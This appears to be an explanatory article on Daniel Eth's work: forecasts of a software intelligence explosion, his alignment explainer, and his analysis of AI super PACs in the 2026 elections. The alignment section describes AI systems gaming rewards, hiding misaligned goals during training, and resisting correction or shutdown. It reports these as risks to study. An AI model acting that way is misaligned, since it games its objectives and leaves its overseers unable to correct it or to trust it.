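Eth and Davidson offer several replies. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also test an idea on a small system and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant labour would let researchers run experiments more carefully, with fewer bugs, and stop them earlier when the answer was clear. Research could also shift to prompting and scaffolding, which need little compute, or even to AI that engineers design explicitly rather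 than train.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge in a footnote that the first of these replies has a gap. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the best current model, they grow as the models do, and more efficient training doesn't increase the number that a company can run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested the objection on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, and the condition for an explosion reduces to the one Eth and Davidson use. If σ is below 1, scarce compute caps research output however much labour there is. An explosion would then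 require better software to make discoveries so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Their result depends on what counts as an input. Using raw compute, they estimate σ at 2.58, which favours an explosion. Using near-frontier experiments instead, they estimate it at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour alone achieves nothing. The objection therefore depends on the gap in the first reply.

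Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle the question. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This implies that the number of frontier experiments a firm could run never changed, even though that number is the input their second model is about. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

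Later theory also leaves the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better technology adds to research, by getting more work from each chip and by shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. This improves on a model that starts from full automation, but the paper's analysis excludes, by design, shortages of compute for training and experiments.

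### Training runs that last months

A new model can't do research until its training is finished, and the largest training runs take months. Even with r well above 1, training time might delay each new generation of ASARA.

Eth and Davidson answer that developers could improve a system between runs, through scaffolding or short bursts of fine-tuning. They could also spend part of every efficiency gain on finishing sooner. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could make a run three times shorter and leave a factor of ten for a more powerful model. If the first run takes T months and each later run takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1, then any number of runs fits into

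T / (1 − k)

months. With a first run of two months the total is 20 months at k = 0.9 and 8 months at k = 0.75. Davidson's separate modelling suggests that retraining would make the passage from ASARA to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

The arithmetic holds only if r stays above 1 after accounting for the shorter training runs, and Eth and Davidson accept that it might not. Still, this obstacle looks weaker than the shortage of compute. Companies choose the length of a training run by weighing cost against delay, and would choose differently if a model became outdated within weeks.

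With both obstacles in mind, Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays constant once ASARA exists and that people do not intervene. They gave the figure in a footnote because they didn't want readers to anchor on it.

### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden (2025) extended the analysis that August, without Eth, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They define ASARA as AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900, but software progress would speed up by far less, because compute stays fixed and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. They assume an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

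They also rework r, starting from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 to account for gains in capability, then raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 to reflect slower growth in compute for experiments, and to 1.7 to allow for algorithms that researchers found only because they had bigger hardware. They expect returns to worsen by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits, which leaves a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

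That median is only just above the threshold, and it depends heavily on the doubling for capability, which comes from small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the estimate would be about 0.85 even before the last deduction.

Their formula also makes the doubling times change more gradually. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p accounts for duplicated work and limited compute. Under their median assumptions, p is 0.3, so at r = 2 a 12-month doubling is followed by one of 10.8 months, compared with 8.5 months in the simpler version.

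Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They conclude that the explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. Three years was roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. These figures refer to overall AI progress, half of which they attribute to software, so three years of progress would take six years' worth of software improvement.

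How long the acceleration lasts depends on the distance to the limits. They estimate this distance at 6 to 16 factors of ten, and acknowledge a fair amount of guesswork. Their forecast lies between the view of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would outlast a single tenfold improvement in algorithms, and the faster median scenario of *AI 2027*. But the model fixes σ at 1, midway between the two cases Whitfill and Wu could not decide on. If near-frontier experiments are essential, the forecast is much too high.

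Davidson has since also addressed a possible shortage of data, in a September 2026 article titled *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*.

### AI research done by AI

When the report appeared, its examples of AI helping with AI research were modest, such as code completion and summaries of papers. By late 2026 agents were doing whole tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents affect its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code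 that runs and serves models.

These figures are good evidence that ASARA is getting closer, but high averages can mislead because ASARA has to manage the hardest tasks as well as the typical ones. Eth and Davidson note that if AI did 95% of the work, people could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. By the same arithmetic, automating 46% of the work would let people put a little under twice as much effort into the rest. Even that overstates the gain, because the 46% is a success rate on one class of tasks, not a share of all research.

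The figures are almost no help in estimating r. That requires knowing how much software improved for a given increase in research effort, and a completion rate measures neither the improvement nor the effort. OpenAI did not hold its computing power constant between March and October, so some of the improvement may have come from more compute. Agents also make r harder to estimate from now on. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. Measuring research effort by counting people would miss that labour and overestimate r.

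Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come closer to testing the loop as it now runs. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, and the paper calls their earlier findings on compute inconclusive. Its condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

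The return to research resembles r but counts both compute and labour as inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on an index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, and take the last quantity to be about 6.5. Each extra point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared.

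On these numbers, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate. But research inputs have probably been growing faster too. A shortfall today also doesn't contradict Eth and Davidson, whose forecast begins only once AI can do all of the research.

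Eth and Davidson wanted companies to measure such things early, because it might be too late to act once clear signs of an explosion appeared. They proposed that developers track software progress and disclose it to trusted third parties, test new models for the ability to automate research, and promise not to exceed some pace, perhaps five times the recent one, without strong security and outside oversight. OpenAI's reports publish some of the information on software progress that the first proposal calls for. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that measurement is becoming more difficult. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety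 rules.

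## Public commentary on AI safety and politics

Eth also writes about AI for a wider audience. Eth's X account is @daniel_271828, after the first digits of the mathematical constant e, and Eth's self-description there is "pro-America, pro-tech, & pro-AI safety". This wording preempts the common criticism that safety rules hold back innovation and give China the lead.

Many of Eth's posts are jokes. On Bluesky, where Eth lists the subject matter as "AI alignment & memes", Eth joked in July 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg's $300 million estate was worth about a third of the cost of an AI researcher. Some of Eth's forum writing is playful too. In an undated comment on the discussion site LessWrong, posted as Daniel_Eth, Eth suggested training a language model to have the opposite of the desired traits and then tricking it into reversing character. Another reader replied that this means building an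 evil model and hoping that it becomes good rather than pretends to be.

Eth expressed the views below between late 2022 and late 2025, except for a few undated comments, and may have changed some of them since.

### The case for alignment in five points

In February 2023 Eth published *The Importance of AI Alignment, explained in 5 points*, partly for people in technical fields who had only vaguely heard of the subject. He published an update, *AI Alignment, Explained in 5 Points (updated)*, in April. The five points are steps in an argument that people should work on alignment now.

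The first step in Eth's argument is that AI able to do almost all human cognitive work is possible. Eth cites the human brain as proof, since it is a physical machine that already does this work. The second step is that such AI might not be far away. In a 2016 survey, most leading AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance of it by 2061, and forecasters on the website Metaculus put even odds on AGI by 2032. Eth also extrapolated from two language models, GPT-3 and PaLM, and estimated that 25 to 50 more years of growth in computing power would bring language models to human level on most of a set of reasoning tasks. That estimate assumed no improvement in algorithms, and the timeline now looks much too slow. Eth's argument requires only a chance of at least 10% within a few decades.

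Eth's argument depends mainly on the third point, that advanced AI might be difficult to direct. Designers who write down a fixed goal tend to leave something out. One AI, trained to maximise points in a boat-racing game, ignored the course and spun in circles collecting the same bonuses. Human feedback helps, but it rewards whatever looks good to the person giving it, so a cleaning robot might learn to sweep the mess under a rug. An AI can also learn a substitute for the intended goal that works only in training. Researchers trained one system on mazes with cheese towards the upper-right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the system often went to the corner anyway.

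A more capable AI would presumably understand what its designers had meant, but Eth argues that this would not change its goals. Similarly, people still enjoy artificial flavours after learning that they evolved to like certain flavours because those once signalled nutrition. The AI might then behave well during training in order to keep its goals. Eth calls this a catch-22. Training can't fully correct the mismatch between the AI's goals and its designers' intentions before the AI understands it, and afterwards the AI has a reason to hide it.

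The fourth point is that failure could be catastrophic. Societies usually fix new technologies after problems appear. Modern seat belts, for example, arrived in 1951, 43 years after the Model T Ford. But an AI that outperformed people at technology, persuasion and hacking could prevent them from correcting it. It would have reason to do so, because it could not achieve its goals if people changed them or switched it off. Finally, researchers can do useful work by studying the inner workings of AI systems and trying to make them honest, while policymakers can help by reducing the pressure to cut corners.

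Few experts deny the first step, but the third is less secure because its examples show small systems going wrong, which is weaker evidence that developers will fail to correct powerful ones. The conclusion still holds if the steps are quite uncertain. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of advanced AI within a few decades, a 30% chance that it is then badly misdirected and a 30% chance that this ends in catastrophe. Together these give a 4.5% risk, which few people would ignore. In a survey Eth cites, most leading researchers gave a similar figure, 1 in 20, as a minimum.

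### Designers' intent or human values

The explainer defines alignment in terms of designers' intent. Eth had argued for this wording in December 2022, when many researchers spoke of aligning AI with "human values". The wording was a change from the 2017 paper, which described expressing human values as half of the alignment problem.

The narrower wording lets people who disagree about politics work together on the technical question of whether an AI does what its developers meant. "Human values" raises the question of whose values, which is a political dispute that engineers can't settle. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls "alignment" a dangerous word because people in the field use it in several senses and confuse one another, so a clearer definition was overdue.

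An AI that faithfully carried out a would-be dictator's intentions would be aligned in Eth's sense, but it might be as dangerous as a misaligned one. A reader commenting on *The Importance of AI Alignment, explained in 5 points* takes the opposite approach and asks developers to instil empathy, respect and basic morality. Eth's definition can accommodate the dictator's case if misuse counts as a separate problem for governments. Solving alignment would then not be enough to make advanced AI safe, though a newcomer might easily assume that it would.

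Eth warns in his explainer that an AI acting as a chief executive would face many trade-offs that nobody had foreseen. Where the designers had no intention, the AI must rely on a general sense of what they would want, which begins to resemble values. The distinction between intentions and values is still worth keeping for research, because an AI that ignores its designers' intentions will not reliably follow their morals either.

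### The pace of AI and the timing of a pause

Some forecasters expect growth in spending on computing power to slow by about 2030, and conclude that AGI will arrive before then or not for a long time. On 25 May 2025 Eth rejected this "2030 or bust" view. Epoch had estimated that better training algorithms contributed about half as much to progress in language models as increases in computing power did. At that ratio, progress would continue at about a third of its previous rate if computing power stopped growing, and at about two thirds if it grew half as fast.

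Eth called this the naive calculation. It treats the two sources as independent, but they may not be. In an undated LessWrong comment, Eth pointed out that Robin Hanson attributes most progress in algorithms to better hardware. If Hanson is right, a halt in compute would slow progress in algorithms too.

Another argument from 2025 concerns what researchers get for their effort. Eth held that a power law links research inputs to outputs, as in the Forethought report's formula S = R^r. Under a logarithmic law, multiplying the input by ten would only add the same fixed amount each time, and progress would soon look negligible beside the effort. Anyone who sees inputs and outputs both growing exponentially will infer a power law. If R grows as e^(gt) and S as e^(ht), then

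S = R^(h/g)

and the growth rate of the output is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of the input. Halving the growth of research inputs would then halve the growth of software, with no cliff in 2030 or any other year. The inference is only as good as the trends, though, and two smooth curves from the past do not show what happens once one of them bends.

Eth again argued from trends on 9 August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. Eth wrote that the model fell short of the company's hype but exactly matched extrapolations from earlier systems, and that readers should therefore discount OpenAI's statements and still expect fast progress.

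*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has an ending in which humanity survives because the leading American developer pauses. On 19 April Eth remarked that many readers had missed the importance of the pause's timing. He considered the pause necessary, but said it worked because it came at almost the perfect moment, after roughly human-level AI and before superintelligence. He said an earlier pause would have given up America's lead for nothing, "and we would have all died".

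The reasoning is sound within the story. A developer can use the time from its lead over rivals only once, and that time improves safety most when there are systems worth studying that can still be controlled. In reality, nobody can be sure of recognising that moment. The remark also applies only if rivals keep going, so it is not an argument against a pause that they have agreed to join.

Eth has defended people who think an AI pause would be ideal but campaign for something weaker. In an undated Effective Altruism Forum comment, posted as Daniel_Eth, Eth compares them to someone who wants a $20 hourly minimum wage but argues for $15 because it could pass. Eth says this is honest as long as the person does not hide their preference for $20.

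### Super PACs as a deterrent

Which AI laws can pass depends partly on money. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new $100 million network of super PACs. These US political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Fortune (2025), the network would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

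In a thread that September, Eth argued that such a fund works mainly by deterrence. If supporting an AI law might bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising, a legislator's safest choice is to avoid the subject, and the fund achieves its purpose without spending anything. The same money can threaten every member of Congress at once. Eth concluded that the industry might gain an effective veto over AI laws.

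Eth's model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake's method was to amass a huge fund, punish candidates who favoured rules it opposed and reward allies in both parties. Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024. Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that the AI donors were drawing on that success.

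A fund of $100 million that spends $10 million on each target can attack ten people. If only ten legislators support a bill, each can expect an attack, but if 200 do, each has a 5% chance of being attacked. The veto depends on legislators believing that few others will join them, on the attacks doing harm, and on nobody paying to defend the targets. All three conditions became harder to sustain in 2026.

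### The 2026 elections

In November 2025, Leading the Future set out to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who had co-written the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. It pledged to keep him out of Congress and spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary the following June. Public First, a rival network that received money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

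A legislator weighing the risk would notice that Bores lost, which fits Eth's account. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally. Piper (2026) reported in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support after the attacks began, and attacks that make their target better known are a poor deterrent. Nathan Calvin also thought the attacks had made the super PAC less intimidating, though he has an interest in saying so because his group, Encode, campaigns for AI regulation. He said in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that Leading the Future entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and did not leave as one.

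The network then became cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The November results were worse for the industry than for its opponents.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
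| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding safety rules for leading developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, teachers' unions | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | As above | All six candidates it opposed lost |

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports these results and also shows that the industry's side spent $27.9 million, while its opponents spent $44.4 million. Eth's argument had suggested this was unlikely. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, although Sledge notes that the company did not allow its donations to be spent on elections. An early sign of this split came in May 2025, when Eth was "surprised and pleased" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to oppose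 a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

The records of the two groups at the bottom of the table are less impressive than they look. Their eleven victories involve ten candidates, because both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, and most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

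The local contests are better evidence of what voters thought of the industry, because they weren't choosing between parties' candidates. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures. The crypto industry had never faced such opposition. A super PAC can frighten legislators over a subject few voters follow, but it has much less power when supporting regulation wins votes.

Fairshake also suffered losses. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates. Crypto did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million spent on competitive races backed winners. That supports a narrower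 version of Eth's claim, since a primary is the main electoral threat to a legislator in a safe seat.

White thinks Fairshake's leverage came largely from legislators' fear and that they now have less reason to be afraid. Hashim expects the same of the AI groups. Both accept Eth's account of how the money works and disagree only with the forecast that it would keep working.

The industry's influence on laws is harder to measure than its influence on elections, because nobody can count the bills that legislators were deterred from writing. Still, the threat did not block the RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, a month after the pledge to stop Bores. Industry support also did not depend on complete opposition to regulation. In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulating, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The group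 may have been trying to influence the content of future laws rather than block them all.

Neither side has won in Congress, and Leading the Future still lacks the national law it wants. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible. Hashim predicts that early in 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, which is pending in the House. The stronger bill would require testing and approval of the most powerful models, and President Trump would have to sign it. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it will be back in 2028.
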